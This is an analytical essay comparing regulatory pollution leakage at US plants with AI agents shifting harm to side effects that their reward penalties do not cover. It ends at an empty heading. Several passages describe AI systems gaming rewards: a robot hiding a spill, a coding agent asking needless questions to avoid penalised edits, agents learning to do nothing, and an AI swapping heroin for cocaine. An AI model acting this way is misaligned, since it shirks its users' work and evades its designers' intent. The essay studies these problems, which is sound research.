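# Where regulatory leakage evidence does and does not predict AI agents' side-effect displacement

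## Partial environmental rules and partial penalties on AI agents

Environmental rules rarely cover all the harm that a factory or power station does. A rule may limit air pollution but not water pollution, or apply in one county but not the next, and firms sometimes respond by shifting pollution to whatever the rule omits. Economists call this leakage. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) worry about something similar with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. A designer can penalise an agent for the side effects the designer thinks of, and the agent may then do the task in a way that causes others.

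One environmental case is Hatfield's Ferry, a coal-fired power plant in south-west Pennsylvania. Five states had sued its owner, Allegheny Energy, over the plant's air pollution, and in about 2006 the company decided to install scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals through the exhaust to catch pollutants before they leave the chimney. *Cleansing the Air at the Expense of Waterways* (Duhigg, 2009) reports that the scrubbers caught more than 150,000 tons of pollutants a year. They also produced dirty water, and from June 2009 the company discharged tens of thousands of gallons of it a day into the Monongahela River, which supplies drinking water to 350,000 people. No federal rule specifically covered such discharges, and the state had proposed limits on some of the chemicals but not on others, including arsenic, chromium and nickel. Allegheny Energy replied that it had built a $25 million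 treatment plant and that the river would dilute the remaining pollutants to safe levels.

The economist Matthew Gibson uses this plant as an opening illustration in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (2016), though he names the wrong river, the Allegheny. The case is a good illustration, but it can't show how much pollution the scrubbers added, because some of it was there before they started running. According to Pennsylvania DEP's *NPDES Permit Fact Sheet* (2022), the state regulator's record of the case, the Monongahela had already exceeded the criteria for dissolved solids and sulfate for several months before December 2008, half a year before the scrubbers were switched on. The state set limits on those two substances. The company appealed, a 2012 settlement gave it six years to comply, and in October 2013 it shut the plant.

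In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write answers that scored well, and subtracted points for length because models trained this way tend to write overly long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Training without the length penalty produced neither the overconfidence nor the extra errors, so the penalty was responsible. A language model that answers questions is very different from an agent that acts on someone's files or machinery, but people have a similar worry about agents, that penalizing one fault will reduce it while creating another that the penalty does not cover.

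### Externalities, and why rules leave things out

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the idea, though not the word, to the economist Arthur Pigou, one of whose examples was industrial smoke. The standard remedy is a corrective tax, which is also named after him. Suppose a ton of soot does $100 of damage to the neighbours and costs the firm nothing to emit, so the firm has no financial reason to cut it. With a tax of $100 a ton, the firm will cut every ton it can avoid for less than $100 and emit only the tons that would cost more to avoid than the damage they do.

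This works well when waste can leave a plant by only one route. But a real plant can release waste into the air, water or land, and a company with several plants can also move production between them. Gibson's version of the ideal policy therefore puts a price on emissions into every medium in every location, equal to the damage that one more unit would do there. Gibson concedes that such a policy may not be feasible.

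Actual rules fall well short of it. They apply to listed pollutants, and the lists differ. Gibson's data, from the federal inventory in which plants report their toxic releases, contain 689 chemicals, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act has 126. Rules also leave out some places and materials. Two Supreme Court decisions removed federal protection from some isolated wetlands and seasonal streams, and coal ash was exempt from much of federal waste law until 2015. Compliance also depends on when someone measures and which measurements count. An earlier US ozone standard used the fourth-highest hourly reading in three years, so the three worst hours did not affect the result.

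Only some of these gaps come from ignorance. Enforcement costs money, and a state negotiating with a plant will consider what it can check as well as what would do the most good. Political opposition also contributes. Duhigg reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to tighten controls on power-plant waste in 2000, but industry lobbyists and officials from 13 states blocked the attempt, leaving discharge standards from 1982 in force. Sometimes the regulator knows about the other harm and accepts it. Gibson quotes EPA guidance that treats the side effects of pollution-control equipment as normal and, in most cases, no reason to go without the equipment. EPA did issue a rule in 2015 on wastewater from air-pollution controls at power stations, six years after the scrubbers at Hatfield's Ferry began operating.

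### The Clean Air Act, county by county

Much of the evidence on how firms respond to partial rules comes from a single law, the US Clean Air Act, because it divides the country into areas that meet its air quality limits and areas that don't. EPA sets national limits on the outdoor concentration of six pollutants, which the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022) lists as sulfur dioxide, particulate matter (roughly, soot and dust), nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide, ozone and lead. If even one monitor in a county reads above a limit, the county is in violation, and EPA, after consulting the state, can designate it a "nonattainment" area. According to EPA's *Process of Working with Areas to Attain and Maintain NAAQS (Implementation Process)*, the state must then write a plan for meeting the limit, generally within 18 to 24 months of the designation. The permits it issues to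 individual plants under the plan typically set an emissions limit for each plant and require equipment that achieves the lowest feasible emission rate. A state that fails to submit or carry out an adequate plan faces sanctions, including a ban on most new federal highway grants.

The state and the plant negotiate the permit, and the plant often chooses how to comply. A wet scrubber is one acceptable way to control particulates, but it produces wastewater.

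A similar plant in a county with clean readings escapes these extra demands. This is close to a natural experiment, because new limits apply to only some plants in the same industry, under the same law and in the same year. It is imperfect because counties are not assigned at random. Gibson defends the comparison by arguing that industrial plants emit only about a quarter of particulate matter, so a county's status depends mostly on things that no single plant controls. Regulators also concentrate on plants near the monitor that recorded the violation, so a plant in a regulated county is not necessarily a regulated plant.

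EPA is still tightening its air-quality limits, but it is slow to apply them. In 2024 it lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A federal appeals court upheld the change in June 2026, but EPA had not yet designated any areas under the new limit, according to the National Law Review's *EPA's Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review* (2026). Lotshaw (2026) reported in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* that by September the agency was appealing a judge's order to make those designations by early February 2027.

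### Rewards, penalties and side effects in AI

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The system produces an answer or takes some actions and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make behavior that received a high reward more likely. After many rounds, the system has a settled way of choosing what to do, which researchers call its policy.

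A program can check the answer to a maths problem or a piece of code and set the reward accordingly, but no such program exists for qualities such as helpfulness, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to supply the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its score then serves as the reward for training the first model. Developers generally add a term that lowers the reward as the first model drifts away from its starting version.

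*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the side-effects problem its standard form for AI agents. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A reward that covers one aspect of the surroundings gives no weight to the others, so an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever scores highest, will do major damage to them for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but according to the paper, the robot could damage many other things in the room, such as an electrical socket or a wall, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every case.

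In symbols, a designer who lists $n$ harms trains the agent on

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 h_1 - \lambda_2 h_2 - \dots - \lambda_n h_n$$

where $h_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th harm and the weight $\lambda_i$ fixes how many points each unit of it costs. Each subtraction is a penalty term. Lamparth and colleagues used a single one, with length as the harm. Anything missing from the list has, in effect, a weight of zero.

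Suppose the robot earns 20 points for delivering the box and loses one for each second it takes. The straight path takes 5 seconds and breaks the vase, a path along the wall takes 7 and shorts out the socket, and a third path takes 9 and damages nothing. With no penalties, the paths score 15, 13 and 11, so training favours the straight one. If the designer subtracts 10 points for a broken vase, the straight path drops to 5 and the wall path scores highest, so the robot spares the vase but shorts out the socket. If the harmless path took 7 seconds and the wall path 9, the same penalty would produce a robot that damaged nothing. The formula alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on what other paths the room offers, how long they take, and which of them the robot finds during training.

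Later work has mostly confirmed that the list will be incomplete. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that its makers have tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but that drives through a puddle at speed and soaks people on the pavement. They think it is infeasible to anticipate every such effect at the design stage. For effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, they suggest adding a penalty after users complain. For dangerous effects, they favour redesigning the reward, but warn that this can introduce new risks and needs exhaustive testing.

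One alternative to the list is to penalise change in general. Amodei and colleagues considered several versions of this and found problems with each. An agent penalised for any difference between the room's current and starting states has a reason to stop other people from changing the room. Penalising an agent for its power to affect things can also backfire, because the agent can reduce that power by smashing the vase now so that it can't smash it later.

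Current practice still relies heavily on specific penalties. *RLVP* (2026), a recipe for training agents, combines a reward for the final outcome with penalties for particular bad steps. Its design rules require that each penalty attach to a concrete action that a program can verify, and that penalties never become the main training signal, because an agent trained chiefly on them can learn to do nothing. The first rule is sensible engineering, but it means that harms no program can verify go unpenalized.

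Reward hacking, a related problem that is easy to confuse with side effects, means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its intended goal. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase on its way to a spill has caused a side effect. If it throws a cloth over the spill so its camera registers a clean floor, it has hacked its reward. Wang and colleagues explain why reward hacking tends to get worse as training goes on. At first a higher score usually means better work, but hard optimization pushes the policy towards unusual outputs. The reward model saw few examples of such outputs, and its scores for them diverge from their quality.

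Both problems can show up in one product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to people's code. Composer lost points for bad edits but not for code it never wrote, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. The case is hard to classify because the agent was mainly doing less of its job, and a few unnecessary questions are a mild harm. But it involves a commercial agent with real users, while most of the other evidence comes from experiments.

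### Why set firms beside AI agents

Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people really care about, which is avoiding what economists call negative externalities. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) draws on another area of economics, the study of incomplete contracts. It argues that a reward function, like a contract between people, cannot specify what to do in every contingency, so AI researchers may be able to learn from that work.

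The formal resemblance is even closer for side effects. Gibson models a firm that uses air pollution and water pollution as inputs to production, like labour or coal, each with its own price. A nonattainment designation raises the price of air pollution and leaves the price of water pollution unchanged. The weight $\lambda$ on a listed harm has the same effect in an agent's reward. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Gibson's price for air pollution includes a regulator's displeasure as well as money, and a reward function has no such term unless someone adds it.

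Environmental rules are a practical comparison because of the data available. Economists have been testing since at least 1996 whether firms move pollution when a rule covers only part of it, using plant-level records and unregulated plants for comparison. Their findings conflict, but the conflicts are useful because they suggest the conditions under which pollution moves. Research on AI systems is not yet that deep. The direct evidence is recent and comes mostly from training experiments, and developers seldom collect the measurements needed to detect a shift. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed published methods for removing a bias from reward models or from the models trained on preferences, and found none that reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved.

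A power company has managers, a budget for new equipment, a reputation to protect and a regulator it will face again next year, while a training run has a score and a very large number of attempts. Some of what economists have learned about partial rules may depend on those features of firms, and some may hold for anything that responds to prices. Before using firms as a stand-in for AI agents, we need to work out which findings belong in each group and what they imply for harms that a designer doesn't penalize.

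## What counts as displacement, and what the inference from firms to agents assumes

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and earns 6 points for every unit the plant makes. Method A takes 1 point off each unit and pollutes the air. Method B takes off 2 and pollutes the water. Method C takes off 4 and is clean. Method E takes off 3 and keeps the neighbours awake with its noise, which nobody thought of when they wrote the reward. The table shows the points left per unit as the designer adds penalties.

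| Method | Harm | No penalty | Penalty of 4 on air | Penalty of 4 on air and on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | air pollution | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | water pollution | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | noise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent uses | | A | B | E |

The air penalty makes the agent switch from polluting the air to polluting the river. Once the designer penalises water pollution too, the agent switches to a method that exposes the neighbours to noise. A further penalty of 4 on noise would lower E to −1, and the agent would then use the clean method, which was available from the start but had always scored lower than another option.

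### Comparing the harm with and without the penalty

Displacement happens when a penalty on one harm causes another harm to rise. To test for it, we have to compare the amount of the unlisted harm with the amount there would have been, at the same time and in the same circumstances, if the designer had never added the penalty. If $h(\lambda)$ is the amount of the unlisted harm when the listed one carries a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the quantity of interest is

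$$D = h(\lambda) - h(0)$$

and there is displacement when $D$ is above zero. In the plant, the air penalty takes water pollution from nothing to one dose per unit produced, so $D$ is one dose per unit.

Comparing pollution before and after a penalty is a poor way to measure displacement. Water pollution might rise after an air penalty because the plant got more orders. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* makes this point about carbon, noting that production and investment also move for reasons unrelated to climate policy, such as growing demand in another region. A before-and-after comparison can also miss displacement. If a river has been getting cleaner for years, an air penalty might slow the improvement, which would be displacement even though water pollution kept falling.

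People who train models can test what happens without a penalty by setting its weight to zero. Lamparth and colleagues did four runs at a length-penalty weight of zero and four at each of two higher weights. Economists have to infer what would have happened without a rule from plants it didn't cover, so on this one point the AI evidence is better than the evidence on firms.

Residual harm is harm outside the rule that would have occurred anyway. If the lorries that collect the plant's product damage the road whichever method the agent uses, the air penalty does not cause the damage. An inspector who saw the road only after the penalty was introduced might still blame the penalty. Some of the best figures on side effects in AI agents have the same limitation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 11 leading models carried out 201 office tasks using software tools.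 The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The benchmark measures finished models and does not vary a penalty, so it can't show how much of this harm a penalty displaced. Some of it may have been displaced by penalties that the developers used in training.

An agent can reduce a penalized harm by doing less of the task, which can look like success. If A is the only method the agent has found, a penalty of 6 on air leaves it with −1 point a unit, so it does best by stopping production. Air pollution falls to zero and no other harm rises, but the plant makes nothing. In the *RLVP* experiments, which used real models, training on a penalty alone likewise brought task success down to zero in every run. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the full *RLVP* recipe cut violations to 0.66 per attempt, from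 3.71 with training on the outcome alone. Task success was about the same with and without the penalty (roughly one in ten, since the model was small), and the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. These figures count only the violations the penalty covers, so they don't show whether some other harm rose.

Holland (2012), in *Spillovers from Climate Policy to Other Pollutants*, found a less obvious case among Californian power stations. Holland compared generating units whose region moved into or out of nonattainment for ozone between 1997 and 2004 with units whose region did not. Regulators in nonattainment regions press power stations to emit less nitrogen oxide, which helps form ozone. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 40%, and unregulated carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 30%. Output also fell by about 30%, and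 once Holland controlled for it, the effect on carbon dioxide was close to zero, which suggests the units emitted less carbon dioxide because they ran less. Only 29 of the 178 units changed status, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Other plants presumably had to generate the missing electricity. Holland notes that cutting output may not reduce emissions when the rules are incomplete, so doing less at one plant may be displacement to another.

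True abatement means that the listed harm falls, the work still gets done, and no other harm rises. If the plant agent has found only A and C, a penalty of 4 on air produces true abatement, because A then scores 1 point and C scores 2, so the agent chooses C. Abatement is harder to establish than displacement, which can be shown by finding a single harm that rose, because a researcher has to rule out a rise in every other harm, including those that nobody thought to measure.

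### How much of the harm moves

Economists express the size of the shift as a leakage rate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel on climate science, defines it for carbon as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. In general,

$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{rise in harm outside the rule}}{\text{fall in harm inside the rule}}$$

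where both changes are relative to a world without the rule. Suppose the plant's drain can take the waste from only 60 of every 100 units, and the agent, which has not found E, makes the other 40 with the clean method. The air penalty then removes 100 doses of air pollution and adds 60 of water pollution, so the leakage rate is 60%. A rate of zero means that nothing moved. Above 100%, the penalty has added more harm than it removed.

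Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected leakage rates from 25 modelling studies of carbon markets and found a range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, which can happen when firms develop cleaner technology because of the carbon price and others then adopt it. These rates are outputs of economic models, not measurements, and they depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the modelled rate was lower when a scheme covered more of the world's emissions. Gibson used plant records to estimate a rate of 57% for particulates that moved between plants of the same company.

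Dividing tons by tons makes sense for carbon dioxide, because a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but it makes less sense for soot, because the harm depends on where the soot is emitted. Gibson's 57% is a share of pounds emitted, and the extra pounds were emitted in counties with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people. The share of the health benefit lost was therefore probably smaller than 57%.

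A leakage rate between air and water pollution is meaningful only if we can compare the two harms on a common scale. Suppose a dose of air pollution does 4 points of damage and a dose of water pollution does 1. A unit made with B then costs society 3 points (2 to produce and 1 in damage), compared with 5 for A and 4 for C, so the displacement was an improvement and B was a better choice than the clean method. If a dose of water pollution also does 4 points of damage, B costs society 6 points, and the penalty has made matters worse than having no penalty at all. Showing that harm moved therefore doesn't show that the penalty failed. For language models, we usually lack even a rough way to weigh one harm against another. The overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found passes the counterfactual test, but calculating its leakage rate requires deciding how many overlong answers are as bad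 as one wrong answer.

### Substitutes and complements

A penalty on one harm can also reduce another. Suppose method A pollutes both the air and the water, and the only alternative is C. A penalty of 4 on air pollution still makes C the better choice, and water pollution disappears too, though nobody penalised it. Economists call two harms complements when penalising one lowers both, and substitutes when penalising one raises the other.

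Holland gives an example of each from power stations facing a price on carbon. A station that can burn either oil or gas may switch to gas, which emits less carbon dioxide and less sulphur dioxide. A station that already burns gas may instead raise its combustion temperature, which cuts carbon dioxide but produces more nitrogen oxide. The same carbon price can therefore reduce or increase other pollution, depending on which adjustment is cheapest for the station.

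How regulators treat the other pollutant also matters. Fullerton and Karney (2018), in *Multiple pollutants, co-benefits, and suboptimal environmental policies*, show this with a model in which that pollutant faces either a tax or a limited supply of permits. Holland explains that a carbon price can't raise nitrogen oxide emissions under a binding cap, where it changes only the permit price, but can raise or lower them if they are taxed instead. An agent that physically cannot open the valve to the river is like the capped firm.

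Gibson's model, in which a firm uses air and water pollution as inputs, offers a way to detect substitution when output is changing at the same time. A third input stands for everything else, such as labour and equipment. It may seem odd to call pollution an input, but a firm that has to pollute less must spend more on something else, just as it would if it lost some of its workers. Under a new air rule the firm makes less, which tends to reduce every input, and it also changes the mix of inputs. Gibson wants to isolate the change in the mix, and does so by assuming that the firm's costs split into two factors:

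$$\text{cost} = f(\text{output}) \times g(\text{input prices})$$

The amount of each pollutant that the firm uses is the derivative of cost with respect to that pollutant's price. Both amounts contain the factor $f(\text{output})$, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, and the ratio of water to air pollution depends only on prices. In the simplest version of the model,

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{water}}{\text{air}}\right) = \text{constant} + s \,\log\left(\frac{p_{\text{air}}}{p_{\text{water}}}\right)$$

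where $p$ is the price of each kind of pollution. If $s$ is positive, a higher price on air pollution raises water pollution relative to air pollution, and the two are "net" substitutes. If $s$ is negative, water pollution falls by a larger proportion than air pollution does, and they are net complements. With only two inputs $s$ can't be negative, because a firm that keeps up its output with less of one input needs more of the other. A third input makes it possible. Gibson also works through a version in which the rule limits the amount of air pollution instead of pricing it, and the prediction is the same.

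The ratio of water to air emissions can show a shift that the totals don't. Suppose a plant emits 100 tons to the air and 100 to the water. After an air rule, it halves its output and emits 20 tons to the air and 80 to the water. The river is cleaner than before, so there is no displacement by the counterfactual test. But the ratio has risen from 1 to 4, and the plant now discharges 60% more to the water per unit of product. If demand recovered and the plant returned to full output without changing how it operates, it would discharge 160 tons to the water.

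The ratio of water to air pollution can rise without any displacement. Suppose a plant fits a filter that halves its air pollution and changes nothing else. The ratio doubles, yet no more waste reaches the river. The elasticity $s$ is also positive, because it is the percentage change in water pollution minus the percentage change in air pollution. Gibson considers a version of this objection and replies that an unchanged level of water pollution still shows substitution, because water pollution would have risen if the firm had held its output steady. That holds for the two-input firm in Gibson's diagram, but not necessarily for a firm that can buy a filter. To show displacement, we therefore need the level of water pollution as well as the ratio. Gibson estimated both, and both rose.

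The difference between the two measures may matter less for AI agents. Designers usually keep a strong reward for finishing the task, so the agent has little room to cut its output. Any drop in output like the one that lowered carbon dioxide emissions in California would then be small, and a change in the mix of harms would more often mean an actual rise in one of them.

### The argument in five premises

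LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that corporations and machine-learning systems both optimise something under explicit constraints and therefore tend to end up at the limit of what the rules permit. For corporations, they cite lobbying as evidence, reasoning that a company that would profit from a law's repeal must already be at that law's limit.

The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, applies this idea to penalties. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. They subtract points for heroin, the AI plans to use cocaine instead, and they have to keep adding patches. The article compares this to people who respond to a ban by doing the nearest thing that is still technically legal, though it warns that people obeying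 laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

The conclusion people draw is that penalising an agent for some harms will cause a lasting rise in others. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent pursues its score, net of the listed penalties.
2. Causing an unlisted harm is a cheaper way to keep that score than the clean way.
3. The agent finds the harmful way.
4. Nothing except the penalties restrains the agent.
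5. The penalties do not catch up in time.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. An agent might not pursue the score. For example, a plant agent trained mainly by copying human operators, and barely on points, might keep using A whatever the penalty, out of something like habit. LaCroix and Bengio prove their claim about the edge only for linear problems and concede that it doesn't hold for every problem. A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that anyone will build a system that maximises a target minus ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed. Developers do now train models on rewards of roughly that form, as the length penalty and *RLVP* show, but training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy maximises it.

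The size of the deduction for using each method matters just as much. If the deduction for the clean method were 1.5 points instead of 4, the agent would respond to the air penalty by using that method, since it would score 4.5 points rather than the 4 it would get from polluting the water. The premise also fails when the harms are complements. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, proves a theorem that seems to support the pessimists, but its model builds in substitution from the start. The theorem concerns an optimizer whose score includes only some of the things that people care about. If the optimization settles down, everything left out of the score ends at its minimum. The model assumes that the things people value compete for the same resources, so neglecting one always frees something for the others.

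Another problem with using the theorem as evidence of displacement is that it applies to the shorter list as well as the longer one. If everything outside the score was already at its minimum before the designer added a penalty, the penalty can't push it any lower. By the counterfactual test, the theorem therefore predicts severe residual harm but no displacement. Displacement can occur only in less extreme cases, where optimization has left some of the unlisted things intact, as the unpenalised plant leaves the river.

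Even a complete list isn't always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions in which an agent that cares about everything people care about can still cause a catastrophe. In a milder case, an agent can shift harm to a listed side effect because its penalty is too small, just as it can to an unlisted one. If air and water carry penalties of 4 in the plant example but noise carries only 0.5, the noisy method scores 2.5 and still beats the clean one.

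Displacement also requires the agent to find the harmful method. An agent that has found only A and C goes straight to the clean method, so it doesn't pollute the river. In Arbital's story, the problem returns each time the AI becomes more capable, because it finds new options. According to the article, this depends on the setting. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other squares does the same job. The example plant is closer to this game than to a real plant, because it has only four methods and all of them can be checked. Gibson's main model takes the firm's technology as fixed, so it covers the choice among known methods but not the discovery of new ones.

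A human manager might know about B and refuse to use it. If she would give up 3 points a unit to avoid fouling the river or keeping the neighbours awake, the air penalty alone would lead her to choose the clean method. Hadfield-Menell makes a related point about contracts. A contract might set a price of $200 for 100 pounds of peas, with no term covering rotten peas, but the buyer won't have to pay for rotten ones because law and custom supply the missing term. An AI agent has nothing comparable unless someone builds it in.

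Finally, the designer may notice the problem. In the plant, adding water and then noise to the list solves it for good, leaving only the damage the agent did in the meantime. In contract theory, parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more, which Hadfield-Menell likens to a designer who expects to revise the reward. This strategy is reasonable when the harm is visible and reversible, but not if the first dose of water pollution kills the river.

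An unlisted harm can also rise as a by-product, which the five premises don't explain because they describe displacement through search for a better score. A wet scrubber, for example, produces dirty water even if nobody at the company was looking for a cheap place to put its waste.

### Why firm data test the premises only together

In a study of firms, economists see only the outcome. They can measure how much water pollution rose at regulated plants, but not how many managers knew about a dirty alternative, or how many of those managers decided against it.

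A hypothetical example shows why this is a problem. An air rule applies to 1,000 plants in one industry, all of them run for profit. Of these, 800 could cheaply pollute the water instead, 400 of those know they could, 240 of those have managers willing to do it, and the regulator fails to catch 120. In another industry, only 200 of the 1,000 plants have that option, but all 200 know about it, 120 are willing to use it, and the regulator catches none of them. An economist would find that 12% of plants in each industry moved their pollution to the water.

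Suppose the managers were replaced with agents that find every method and have no scruples, while the costs and the regulator's success rate stayed the same. In the first industry, 800 plants would try to move their pollution and the regulator would stop half, so 400 plants, or 40%, would succeed. In the other industry, 200 plants, or 20%, would succeed. The correct prediction for agents therefore differs by a factor of two between the industries, even though their firm data were identical.

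Null results raise the same difficulty. If a study finds that firms didn't move their pollution, the reason might be that they had no cheap alternative, in which case agents doing the same work would probably not move it either. But if managers held back because they feared bad press, the finding is no evidence that an agent without that fear would do the same.

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they apply a trial's results to new patients. *Randomised trials in context* summarises the work of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who points out that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in the trial. The claim that it will help anyone in a different population needs its own evidence. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of methodological principles for drug studies, sets out the usual requirement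 that researchers measure and adjust for every factor that both changes the size of the effect and differs between the two populations. For firms and AI agents, those factors include how widely each one searches, what else restrains it and how fast the penalties change. Gibson's data cover emissions, locations and parent companies, but none of these factors.

So nobody can take a leakage rate from power stations and apply it to a coding agent. Firm studies are more informative when they compare firms that differ in just one of these respects, such as how closely the public watches them, because the difference in how much pollution moved is then evidence about a single premise. Training experiments can isolate a condition more directly, since a researcher can change it, hold the others fixed and retrain the agent.

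## When firms move pollution and when they do not

The argument from firms to agents depends on unlisted harm being an easier way to keep up the score than working cleanly. For a firm, the score is roughly its profit, and working cleanly means buying equipment, changing materials or making less. Economists rarely know what each option would have cost a particular plant, but they can observe what plants did when a rule made one kind of pollution more expensive. Some companies moved all the pollution they were meant to cut, while others moved no detectable amount.

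### From the air to the water

The best evidence that pollution moves from air to water comes from Gibson, who used the federal inventory of toxic releases for 1992 to 2014. Companies supply the figures, mostly from engineering calculations instead of measurements. The EPA can fine a company for a false report but not for reporting high emissions, which weakens the incentive to under-report.

Gibson found that in counties that violated the particulate limit, plants close to a monitor that recorded a violation cut their air emissions sharply, but the effect disappeared about a kilometre away. Gibson therefore counted a plant as regulated only if it was within 1.07 km of such a monitor, and compared changes at those plants with changes at all the others over the same years. According to the 2016 working paper, regulated plants cut their particulate emissions to the air by 38%. In the 2019 published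 version, Gibson reports that their emissions to water rose by 105% and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%.

These plants emit about six times as much pollution to the air as to the water, so a doubling of water pollution is smaller by weight than the cut in air pollution. For a plant that emits 6 tons to the air and 1 ton to the water, a 38% cut removes about 2.3 tons from the air and a 105% rise adds about 1 ton to the water. The leakage rate by weight is therefore a little under 50%. This figure is rough because the two percentages are averages over different sets of plants.

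The extra water pollution came from plants that were already discharging to water. Gibson found no plant that started discharging to water after the rule. The result therefore shows that firms used existing outlets more, but gives no evidence that they looked for new ones.

Industries seem to have differed in whether they shifted pollution to water or to land. Metal-processing plants roughly tripled their releases to water but cut those to land by 78%. Power and other utility plants cut air emissions by 58% and increased releases to land more than fivefold, while wood-products plants cut air emissions by 65% and tripled releases to land. These estimates rest on few regulated plants, and in many cases Gibson cannot rule out that the industries responded alike.

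The overall water result has a weakness too. When Gibson tried several distances other than 1.07 km, water pollution still rose, but at some distances the rise was no longer statistically significant. But regulated plants that emitted nothing to the air had nothing to cut under the air rule, and their water pollution barely changed, as we would expect if the rule caused the rise at the other plants.

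### Between plants of the same company

A company can also obey an air rule by polluting the air somewhere else. Gibson looked at companies that had a regulated plant in one county and other plants in counties that met the limits. In the published version, regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the company's unregulated plants by 11%.

The leakage rate of 57% for these companies comes from the 2016 working paper, in which the corresponding rise was 13%. The average company with a regulated plant had 1.4 of them, each emitting 8,970 pounds a year before the rule. It also had 21 unregulated plants in the same broad industry, each emitting only 717 pounds. The sums are

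$$\text{cut} = 1.4 \times 0.38 \times 8970 \approx 4772 \text{ pounds}$$

$$\text{rise} = 21 \times 0.13 \times 1.4 \times 717 \approx 2740 \text{ pounds}$$

and the second figure is 57% of the first. The total rise is thus made up of small increases at many plants, and it is sensitive to the estimated percentage. Putting in the published 11% and leaving everything else alone brings the rate down to about 49%. The estimate also loses statistical significance when Gibson counts only sister plants in the same narrow industry, because few regulated plants have any.

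*Intrafirm Leakage*, a working paper by Soliman (2020), found a much larger effect under a different rule. In 2004, a stricter ozone standard extended regulation to about 200 more counties. Factories contribute to ozone indirectly, by emitting volatile organic compounds (vapours from solvents and fuels, for example) that help form it in sunlight. Soliman studied plants owned by publicly listed companies. The federal inventory often doesn't record that a subsidiary belongs to a larger company, so Soliman matched company names partly by whether they produced the same search-engine results.

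Regulated plants in the dirtiest industries cut these emissions by between 19% and 24%. Unregulated plants with the same owner, in the same industry, raised theirs by 28% to 30%. The average company had about as many unregulated plants as regulated ones, and they were about equally dirty, so the rise was enough to cancel the cut. Soliman added up emissions across whole companies and found no detectable fall. Companies with more than one regulated plant emitted more in total. Companies under the rule also increased the number of plants they ran in unregulated areas by about 8%.

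Full leakage is a strong claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. The rise at existing sister plants is small and statistically insignificant until Soliman compares plants within the same county and year. That adjustment is reasonable because import competition and the shale-gas boom hit some counties much harder than others over the same period, but depending on it makes the result less secure. The increase at companies with several regulated plants is more secure because it appears without the adjustment. For the average company, the failure to detect a fall in total emissions doesn't show that there was none.

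Soliman's explanation of why companies shift production is more useful here than the exact rate. Suppose a company makes synthetic rubber at two plants and a rule forces one of them to cut back. Customers still want rubber and can buy it from the other plant, so expanding there becomes more profitable. A concrete company can't shift production this way, because concrete costs too much to haul over long distances. Soliman found leakage in industries whose goods are easy to transport and roughly none in those whose goods aren't, though the estimates for both groups are imprecise and the difference between them is not always statistically significant. Soliman also found no leakage to sister plants in a different industry, which can't make the same product.

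Opening a new plant costs more than expanding an old one. Soliman found that only the most productive companies opened one, presumably because they produce enough for the savings to cover the cost. The least productive companies were more likely to close the regulated plant. A shortage of money did not make companies shift more.

### China's energy quotas

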